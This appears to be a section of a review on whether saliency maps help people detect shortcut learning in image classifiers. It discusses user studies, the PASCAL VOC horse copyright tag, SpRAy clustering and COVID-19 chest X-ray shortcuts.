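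However, the accuracy test wasn't very sensitive. Only the zebras in the marked test set had watermarks, and watermarks can't raise accuracy much when the network already recognises most zebras without them. Adding watermarks to horses and counting how many the network classifies as zebras, as the spurious score does, might have revealed the shortcut just as early.

A second experiment used photographs of actions that usually have the same kind of background in training, such as climbing on a rock wall. The researchers compared a network trained on these with a less biased one that was also trained on some images with other backgrounds. The person had a higher score in the less biased network for all three actions examined, and the scores of rock, water and sea generally fell. But the person was the most influential part in only one of the six combinations of network and action, so even the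 less biased network seems to depend heavily on backgrounds. The less biased network was also trained with random cropping and flipping, which may explain some of the difference.

The watermark test confirms a suspected shortcut, because the researchers told the segmentation program to look for watermarks. The action experiment is closer to discovery, because an auditor who lists the ordinary contents of a scene might be surprised to find "rock" ranked above "person". The segmentation program can also choose the parts itself, which might reveal a cue that nobody had listed. But it would still have to recognise the cue as an object, so this approach is unsuited to a colour shift or a faint sensor pattern.

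### Several patterns behind one attribute

A network may recognise the same attribute from different parts of different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAR to separate these patterns. It calculates the partial correlation for each image instead of using median ranks, which gives two maps per image. The *shortcut map* shows where the audited model agrees with the attribute model beyond what the balanced model explains. The *task map* shows where the audited model agrees with the balanced model beyond what the attribute model explains.

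The audit keeps the positive values of both maps and looks for recurring patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation, which here describes each image as a mixture of eight patterns. Eight is a convenient number to inspect, not an estimate of how many shortcuts exist. The audit used LRP for a ResNet-50 and the transformer version of LRP for a vision transformer, with Grad-CAM as an additional check for the ResNet-50.

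The experiments cover five datasets, each with one attribute strongly associated with the label: CelebA, CheXpert, waterbirds and landbirds on matching backgrounds, tissue samples from different medical centres, and skin photographs from two sources. The researchers could check the locations in the bird pictures because they had pasted the birds onto the backgrounds and knew which pixels belonged to the birds. Birds cover 13.4% of the image on average. When the researchers pooled all images, 57.5% of the strongest task regions were on the bird, but only 7.9% of the strongest shortcut regions were. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because randomly chosen regions would miss the bird 86.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the shortcut regions. In each of the eight patterns, the shortcut regions overlapped the bird even less.

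Achara and colleagues also tested whether the patterns help an auditor find misclassified images. They learned the patterns and their error rates from half of the test set, then used them to pick the riskiest 20% of the other half. These images accounted for 32–74% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network, compared with 20% for a random choice.

But one number per image, the partial correlation behind the task map, did better in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network. The images where it was lowest contained 35–80% of the errors. Patterns that also included the maps' negative values usually did slightly better still. The correlation with the attribute model found only 17–37% of the errors, in three cases fewer than a random choice would. So the audited model's map predicts errors mostly through its difference from the balanced model's map, not its resemblance to the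 attribute model's.

This may be because each map is for the class its network predicts. If the audited model classifies a face as blond and the balanced model doesn't, their maps are for different classes and will probably differ for that reason. The auditor could find such images without maps by listing those on which the two models disagree. With two classes, exactly one model is wrong on each such image. Achara and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this baseline.

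The evidence for using separate patterns is stronger when the maps guide a repair. Achara and colleagues weakened the shortcut regions and strengthened the task regions inside the networks, much as in the OSCAR test. With one pooled map, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups changed by −6.2 to +3.0 percentage points. With separate patterns, the gap shrank in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, and always by more than with the pooled map. Pooling therefore seems to lose information about where the networks find the attribute.

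The groups of images are only moderately reproducible. After all three networks were retrained, 26–53% of the riskiest images were the same as before, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The method also shares OSCAR's ambiguity about bright regions. Achara and colleagues separated the regions that both networks rank higher than expected from those that both rank lower. The higher-ranked regions formed recognisable shapes, such as faces or the shadow of breast tissue on an X-ray, while the lower-ranked ones were mostly diffuse or lay along the borders.

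The method finds new patterns only for an attribute that the auditor already suspects. Achara and colleagues suggest looking for other attributes with slice discovery, a family of methods that search for groups of images on which a model performs badly. The auditor would then have to work out what the images in such a group have in common, label that attribute, and train a new attribute model and a new balanced model for it.

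## Studies of people who look for shortcuts with maps

Even after a dataset-level audit, someone has to look at the highlighted regions and decide whether to trust the model. A map that highlights a tag perfectly is of little use if viewers approve the model anyway, so some researchers have tested the viewers as well as the maps.

### Ratings with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people for the user study in their 2022 paper. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible shortcuts.

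One kind of explanation was SmoothGrad maps. Another was a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The third was TCAV, which scores how strongly a class depends on a named concept, such as floppy ears. In a control condition, participants saw only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings, with an asterisk for results that the researchers report as statistically significant:

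| | Clean model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

Without an explanation, the shortcut model looked fine to both groups. With SmoothGrad, its median rating was 3, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The median was below 3 only when participants had both TCAV and a warning, and Adebayo and colleagues count only that result as a rejection.

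A median of 3 isn't a detection, because 3 is the middle of the scale and the median doesn't show how many people would have rejected the model. If 25 people rate a model, the median is 3 when all of them are unsure, but also when 12 answer "definitely not", 12 answer "definitely" and one is unsure. In both cases, fewer than half would reject it. Clean models also got a median of 3 from warned participants who saw only predictions, and from both groups that saw influential training images, so an auditor who knew only the median couldn't tell whether the model was clean.

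Comparing the ratings of the clean and shortcut models is more informative. By this measure, SmoothGrad did as well as TCAV. With either method, the shortcut model's median rating was one point below the clean model's, whether or not participants were warned. The warned TCAV group rated both models one point lower than the unwarned group, so the rejection may be due to greater suspicion of all models rather than a better ability to tell them apart. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though, and the full distributions might show a difference between the two methods.

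Researchers who count only rejections can easily mistake general suspicion for an ability to detect shortcuts. Suppose 40% of people reject a model that uses a shortcut and 20% reject a clean one. If a new kind of map raises these figures to 60% and 40%, people catch more shortcut models only because they reject more models of both kinds.

TCAV also succeeded at confirming a shortcut that someone already suspected. It scores only concepts that someone has chosen and collected example images for, so it can't score tags unless someone has thought of them. Adebayo and colleagues found that the scores for other concepts didn't reveal the shortcut.

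A warning didn't help people who saw SmoothGrad maps, which is more surprising because the SSIM scores in the same paper suggested that maps could confirm a visible cue. The dog photographs may be part of the reason, because the clean models' maps of them also resembled the ideal tag-only map. A warned participant who looked for a bright tag might have found one in the maps of both kinds of model.

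### Four faults, three of them obvious

The 2022 study built on a smaller one with 54 participants, which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) describe in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They compared a clean dog-breed classifier with four faulty conditions:

- a shortcut model, trained on images in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles;
- a model trained on random labels;
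- a model whose last layer had random weights;
- a clean model that had to classify breeds it had never seen.

Participants played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images of four breeds at a time with the model's predictions and its maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale. The median ratings were:

| | Clean model | Shortcut model |
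|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

The two-point drop for plain gradients and SmoothGrad is the best evidence from these studies that maps can help people notice a shortcut. For each kind of map, most participants said their reason was that it hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. The abstract's statement that people relied mainly on the model's predictions applies to the other three faults. Those faults produce wrong answers that people will notice if they recognise the breed, whereas a shortcut model's answers on marked images are usually right.

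Some participants still recommended the shortcut model, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that even a map that can reveal a shortcut may not lead to reliable decisions. Integrated gradients didn't help. With its maps, participants on average rated the shortcut model slightly higher than the clean one (3.05 against 2.81). Participants also rated the clean model lower with these maps than with the others, so they may have found the maps unconvincing whatever the model.

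A separate experiment without participants gave a different ranking of the methods. The researchers trained a network on images with all birds against a sky and all dogs against a bamboo forest, and it classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy. They compared its maps with an ideal map that puts all attribution on the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.62 for plain gradients, 0.63 for SmoothGrad and 0.70 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients therefore scored highest of the three, although they had helped people least. The networks and tasks differed, but this is a reason not to use such scores to predict how useful a map will be to a person.

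Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the SSIM scores that the maps can diagnose a background shortcut. They compared the scores with that of random noise, which was almost zero, but a clean model's maps would have been a better reference. The 97% accuracy doesn't rule out that the network also used the animals, the objection Zhou and colleagues raised to a similar benchmark.

Two differences between the studies could each explain why SmoothGrad did better with people in 2020 than in 2022. In the 2020 study, every breed had a shortcut, the cue filled the whole background, and the shortcut model's test images all contained it, whereas the 2022 study tied each cue to a single class. The 2020 participants were also more experienced, with over 80% reporting past experience with machine learning.

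### Maps that give away the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether people would do better with better maps, using an artificial "oracle" map along with SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

The participants, who all had some machine-learning experience, chose between two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One had learned from a dataset whose positive examples were all cars, vans or trucks. Participants studied 32 example images with both networks' predictions, then answered 12 questions about which network was more likely to classify a particular image correctly and three about which to deploy. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer.

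When a network had detected a bus or train, the oracle map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular region if there was no vehicle. If it had detected neither, the map highlighted some other object. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' maps therefore always indicated the right answer. One group saw maps only with the examples, and another saw them with the questions too.

| | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
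|---|---|---|
| No map | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

Im and colleagues found no significant difference from the group without maps after correcting for multiple comparisons. Even with the oracle map, people chose correctly only 76% of the time, and they interpreted its simple rules in very different ways. The oracle is an upper bound on the information in a map, but people may need practice to use that information.

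The study is too small to show that maps don't help. After one exclusion, it had 42 people across seven settings, or about six in each. The published margins of error match a calculation that treats the 90 answers from six people as independent. This probably understates the uncertainty, because someone who misunderstands a network will tend to get several questions wrong. Even by that calculation, a difference in accuracy on the first task would have to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. SmoothGrad's two results on that task, 12 points above the control and 19 below it, could both be due to chance.

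The written answers suggest that maps can also distract people. In the blurring task, a network that had found no bus or train usually gave the same answer after blurring. Judging by the published percentages, five of the six participants without maps described this pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 500 times, although this is one of several possible comparisons. One participant with Grad-CAM maps wrote instead that the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

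In the first task, five of the 12 people with the oracle map mentioned that one network responded to cars, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with real maps. Im and colleagues report that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but in this task the numbers support that only for the oracle map. Im and colleagues didn't test shortcuts, and they name spurious correlations as an open question. But detecting cars instead of buses is a fairly blatant fault in a network, and real maps didn't clearly help people see it.

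### Trust ratings without a fault to find

Asking people whether a saliency map is convincing is easier than testing whether they can use it to find a fault. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate maps from three kinds of network. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to provoke mistakes. The third had adversarial training and a step that smooths the network's feature maps.

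| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information to understand the model's decision" (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification" (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

The students trusted the ordinary network least, although it was the most accurate on ordinary images. They didn't know which network had produced which map, so their trust must have depended largely on how the maps looked. Their preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the other networks withstand deliberately altered images much better. But none of the networks had a known fault, so the ratings can't show whether the maps would have revealed one.

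In their comments, the students praised maps that matched the object and criticised ones that highlighted irrelevant pixels. If a model relied on a hospital tag, this standard would rightly lower their trust when the map highlighted the tag, but would wrongly raise it when the map missed the tag and showed only the bone. For example, the Grad-CAM map of the sheep from Bacha and George would meet this standard even though the model misclassified the sheep.

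### What the participants didn't have

Participants in the 2020 and 2022 studies had no model they knew to be clean to compare with the suspect one, so they couldn't learn what a normal map looks like for that network and task. Those in the 2020 study did rate a clean model, but nobody told them which one it was. Im and colleagues' participants could compare two networks directly, but didn't know which was faulty.

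The tasks were also short. In the 2020 study, each person answered 21 questions and one repeated question that checked their attention. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a practitioner would inspect the maps of many inputs one by one and form a hypothesis about the model. An auditor could then spend days testing it, whereas the studies mostly measure first impressions. The mixture of models may also have influenced these impressions. Four of the five conditions in 2020 were faulty, and three of those involved plainly wrong answers, which could make a shortcut model seem acceptable by comparison.

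Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the model's predictions because the dog breeds were familiar, and that it's unclear what people would do in a field they don't know. With X-rays, for example, a layperson might depend more on the maps but be unable to tell whether a bright region is medically relevant.

Clinicians would know that a hospital tag has nothing to do with arthritis, so experiments with dog owners and students may underestimate how well clinicians would spot shortcuts. Their expertise would help less with a cue that looks like ordinary anatomy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* points out that networks can identify a patient's sex or race from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't name features they could use to do the same reliably. A map might correctly highlight the part of the brain the network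 used without leading a clinician to suspect a shortcut.

People can also struggle to find a model's mistakes when the explanation isn't a heatmap. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), which Adebayo and colleagues cite, people struggled to find the mistakes of a linear model of house prices even though they could see its coefficients, which describe a linear model completely.

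### A fairer test

A fairer test would measure the three kinds of detection separately. To test confirmation, the experimenters would name the cue, show participants marked images and ask whether the model relies on it. To test discovery, they would give participants the training images without hints, let them choose which maps to inspect, and ask them to name or outline the cue. To test flagging, they would show only unmarked images and ask whether the model has learned a shortcut. In each test, participants should also judge clean models so that the experimenters can count false alarms.

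Results for marked and unmarked images should stay separate. The test should also include several networks, because in the cat-and-car experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Grad-CAM usually pointed to the missing mark, but not for the sheep.

Participants would also need some practice and maps from several models they know to be clean. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from thousands of labelled maps before its test, while the people in these studies had to judge unfamiliar maps with little or no feedback. Participants could practise on labelled clean and shortcut models, then judge new models with different cues. For medical images, participants should include clinicians who would use or approve such a model.

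The groups would have to be much larger than six. If each person judges one shortcut model, and maps raise the share of correct rejections from 50% to 70%, a study needs about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of a significant result. Fewer people are enough if each judges several models, provided the analysis doesn't treat one person's answers as independent.

The control group should have a realistic alternative to maps, such as a tool for erasing or pasting parts of an image and seeing whether the prediction changes. If both groups had equal time, the experiment would show whether maps help people find a shortcut they would otherwise miss.

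## Reported cases from real datasets

In the best-known real cases, researchers found shortcuts that nobody had planted, in data that others were already using. Two of these cases, dating from 2015 to 2020, are documented well enough to show what the maps contributed. Neither relied on one of the four methods in its usual form.

### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used it to compare a neural network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older method that summarises small-scale patterns in the whole image and in seven parts of it, then combines these summaries linearly into a score.

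The researchers wanted to know how much each classifier relied on an object's surroundings, and had no particular reason to suspect a problem with the horse images. Average precision on horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a horse above the others, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. The researchers computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For one horse image, the Fisher vector classifier's map put almost all the attribution in the bottom left corner, where they found a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse images in the dataset, which was eight years old by then, had such a tag, and the tagged images came from the same online collection of horse pictures.

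The scores alone would not have led anyone to the tag. In hindsight, the Fisher vector classifier's 80.5% on horses was suspiciously close to the network's score. The gap was one point, compared with about 12 points on average across all classes (60.0% against 72.1%). But the gap was even smaller for sofas and chairs.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe the tests that confirmed the shortcut. When they removed the tag from a horse image, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. The classifier also recognised a larger share of tagged horses than untagged ones, but this is weaker evidence than the edits because photographs from one website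 may be easier to classify for other reasons. The edits change only the tag, but they are individual examples, and nobody calculated a spurious score for the classifier.

It is unclear whether any of the four methods would have exposed the tag. Grad-CAM needs convolutional layers, which a Fisher vector classifier doesn't have. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with plain gradients, but on networks that play the video game Breakout. As those networks learned to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks, LRP assigned more and more attribution to the tunnel, while the gradient maps never highlighted it.

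### What clustering the maps added

Individual maps revealed the horse tag four years before Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced their clustering method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). They developed it because examining maps one by one takes too long for a large dataset. SpRAy groups the maps of each class, so a person only has to inspect a few examples from each group.

SpRAy first shrinks every map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells and links each map to the maps most similar to it. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, let $W$ be the table of these values, and let $D$ be a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The matrix

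$$L = D - W$$

then has one eigenvalue of zero for every group of maps that has no links to the rest. For example, if four maps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. There is now only one zero, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for such jumps, using a rescaled version of $L$.

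The Fisher vector classifier's maps of horses formed four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide pictures. The tags formed two groups because their position in the shrunken map depends on the picture's shape. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves, or the neural network's maps, they found only one main group. The groups in the Fisher vector maps therefore reflected what this classifier had learned, not just visible differences between the photographs.

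The researchers also ranked the 20 classes by how clearly each class's maps separated into groups, and horses came first for the Fisher vector classifier. An auditor who didn't know about the tag could have used this ranking to decide which classes to inspect first. The researchers used recommended settings and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, so the method probably didn't depend on their knowing about the tag.

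Using SpRAy, the researchers found a new shortcut, this time in how the neural network recognised aeroplanes. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded wide photographs above and below by repeating the edge pixels. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this produced smooth blue bands. One group of maps had strong attribution along the top and bottom borders, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by hand.

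To check whether the network used the bands, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the space in other ways. On photographs of aeroplanes, each alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, and random noise lowered it most. On other photographs, bands of a suitable constant colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger for bands at the top and bottom than for bands at the sides, as expected if the network had learned to associate them with sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues don't think the network depended mainly on the bands, but this is a clear case in which maps helped to discover an unsuspected shortcut in a neural network and a behavioural test confirmed it.

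### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these teams had taken the X-rays of infected patients from one source and the rest from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built networks the same way to find out what the networks learned. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

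The first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The networks performed very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the networks didn't explain it. A difference in what counted as a positive case didn't explain it either, because the drop remained when the Spanish positives included only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

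The maps thus had no part in flagging these networks. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* also reports that the search for specific shortcuts began after the drop in performance. For this search, DeGrave and colleagues used *expected gradients*, an extension of integrated gradients that averages the result over many baseline images:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

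Here $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $x'$ is a random X-ray from the training images without COVID-19.

In the earlier two-pixel example, integrated gradients with a black baseline gave a missing mark an attribution of 0. If half of the baseline images contain the mark, expected gradients gives the missing mark −0.5, which can show that its absence counted against a class. But a mark that is present then gets only 0.5 instead of 1.

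DeGrave and colleagues also say that methods of this type are provably guaranteed to give importance to important pixels. That claim is too strong if "important" means that the decision depends on the pixel, as the earlier $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example showed.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. They also highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one COVID-19 X-ray, the brightest areas were the two bottom corners.

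DeGrave and colleagues also used a CycleGAN, a pair of neural networks that learned to turn X-rays with COVID-19 into X-rays without it, and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. These changes show how the two groups of images differ, but not necessarily which differences a classifier uses. The team's classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so they relied on at least some of the changed features. Because the CycleGAN changed the lungs and the markers together, this result doesn't separate their effects.

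To test how much side markers affected a network's predictions, DeGrave and colleagues edited only that feature. In the published example, they exchanged the markers of two X-rays, one with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the published p-values, only four of these patches raised the negative X-ray's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive one's as much. A large change in odds does not necessarily change the diagnosis. If the initial odds were one to a billion, a millionfold increase would raise them only to one to a thousand.

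The maps may have been most useful for revealing a cue that is harder to guess than a marker. They highlighted the shoulders and collarbones in COVID-19 X-rays but not in the others. The researchers noticed that the shoulders tended to be at the upper edge of the COVID-19 X-rays and slightly lower in the rest. When they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 increased by a factor of about 700, again more than for all but four of 1,000 random patches.

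Testing on an outside dataset may not expose every shortcut, because some shortcuts also work there. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could still identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or back to front, on images from the other dataset. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that uses it can still perform well on the outside one. Maps might help here, but a patient's sex may not correspond to a single region that a reader would recognise.

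### What the success stories leave out

These cases show that maps can help expose real shortcuts, but not how often they do. If published studies reported ten shortcuts found with maps, those could come from 20 audits of models with shortcuts, a success rate of 50%, or from 1,000 audits, a success rate of 1%. A team that finds a shortcut such as a watermark has something to publish, but a team that sees nothing unusual in its maps and releases a faulty model usually doesn't know that it missed anything.

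Lapuschkin and colleagues' work is unusual in reporting a shortcut that they missed when inspecting individual maps. Only the clustering revealed the reliance on image borders in the aeroplane class. Nobody knows how many other shortcuts both methods missed in those 40 combinations of class and classifier.

Hindsight also makes the maps seem clearer than they were. DeGrave and colleagues already knew that their networks failed on outside data when they examined the maps, so a highlighted diaphragm or image edge was an obvious candidate for a shortcut. They had no maps from a network known to be free of shortcuts for comparison. In the horse case, the map was made before anyone knew of a fault, so it is better evidence that maps can reveal unknown shortcuts.

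Some maps have looked reassuring even though the data were biased. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a COVID-19 classifier by Bassi and Attux. Its LRP maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but Bassi and Attux found evidence of bias in their data. The classifier may have used both real signs of the disease and the bias, in which case the maps were correct but incomplete.

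Other studies offer only a few maps as reassurance. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* shows Grad-CAM maps of three slices and concludes that the model focuses on relevant locations. If a model relied on something irrelevant in 30% of slices, three randomly chosen maps would all look fine about a third of the time, even if Grad-CAM were perfect. Authors may also choose their clearest examples, which weakens the evidence further.

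Diffuse shortcuts are probably underrepresented in the reported successes, because they give a map no particular place to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection. Without using maps, the researchers trained a separate network to detect each property and tested whether its output distinguished the two classes. They found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. Each detector covers only the property it was trained on, so researchers still have to suspect a property, such as sharpness, before they can test for it.

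There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which one of the four methods exposed an unsuspected shortcut in a deployed medical system. Recent dataset-level audits, such as OSCAR's on CheXpert, start from an attribute someone already suspects.

### Maps of ordinary models also miss the target

An auditor can make the opposite error and reject a sound model because its map highlights the wrong place. The CheXlocalize study of chest X-rays shows how easily this could happen. It compared seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on networks that detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of the findings on the 668 test X-rays, and three others marked the same images to measure how well a person could match those outlines.

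Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, ahead of integrated gradients, but all seven did worse than the second group of radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower than the radiologists', and its peak fell inside the outline 29% less often. It did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76% lower. But for two findings, its overlap was significantly better than the radiologists'.

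These networks had no planted shortcut, but nobody had shown that they had no natural ones. A poor match could therefore mean a faulty network, a faulty map or both, and the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations. A single off-target map thus gives an auditor only weak evidence of a shortcut. Suppose 10% of models rely on a shortcut, and a map misses the expert's outline on 80% of images for those models and on 40% for sound ones. One miss then raises the probability of a shortcut only from 10% to 18%.

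The way a map misses is more informative. In the benchmark, Grad-CAM's regions were often too large or merged several separate findings into one, as one would expect from a coarse grid. The horse maps instead repeatedly highlighted the same corner, which contained nothing related to a horse, so the researchers had a specific object to remove.

The benchmark also suggests that Grad-CAM could miss one of the best-known medical shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a thin tube that is visible on later X-rays, so a network can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two chest X-ray collections when the researchers excluded images with drains, though part of the fall may have occurred because the remaining cases were milder. This test can be done without a saliency map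 if researchers know which patients had a drain.

CheXlocalize groups chest drains with pacemakers and other tubes as "support devices". The network identified support devices accurately, with an AUC of 0.969, so it presumably used the devices themselves. But Grad-CAM's peak fell on a device in only 36% of the images, while the radiologists' point did in over 90%. If Grad-CAM often misses thin tubes in a network trained to find them, then a map that doesn't highlight a drain is weak evidence that a network trained to find collapsed lungs ignores the drain.

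Correcting a model's maps doesn't necessarily correct the model either. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) trained networks to ignore features outside the regions that experts had marked as relevant. This could improve accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but the improvement wasn't strongly related to how far the maps had moved towards the experts' regions. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a particular part of the image. For example, a network that relies on the overall contrast of an X-ray could continue to do so using only the pixels inside the lungs, and its map would then match the expert's outline.
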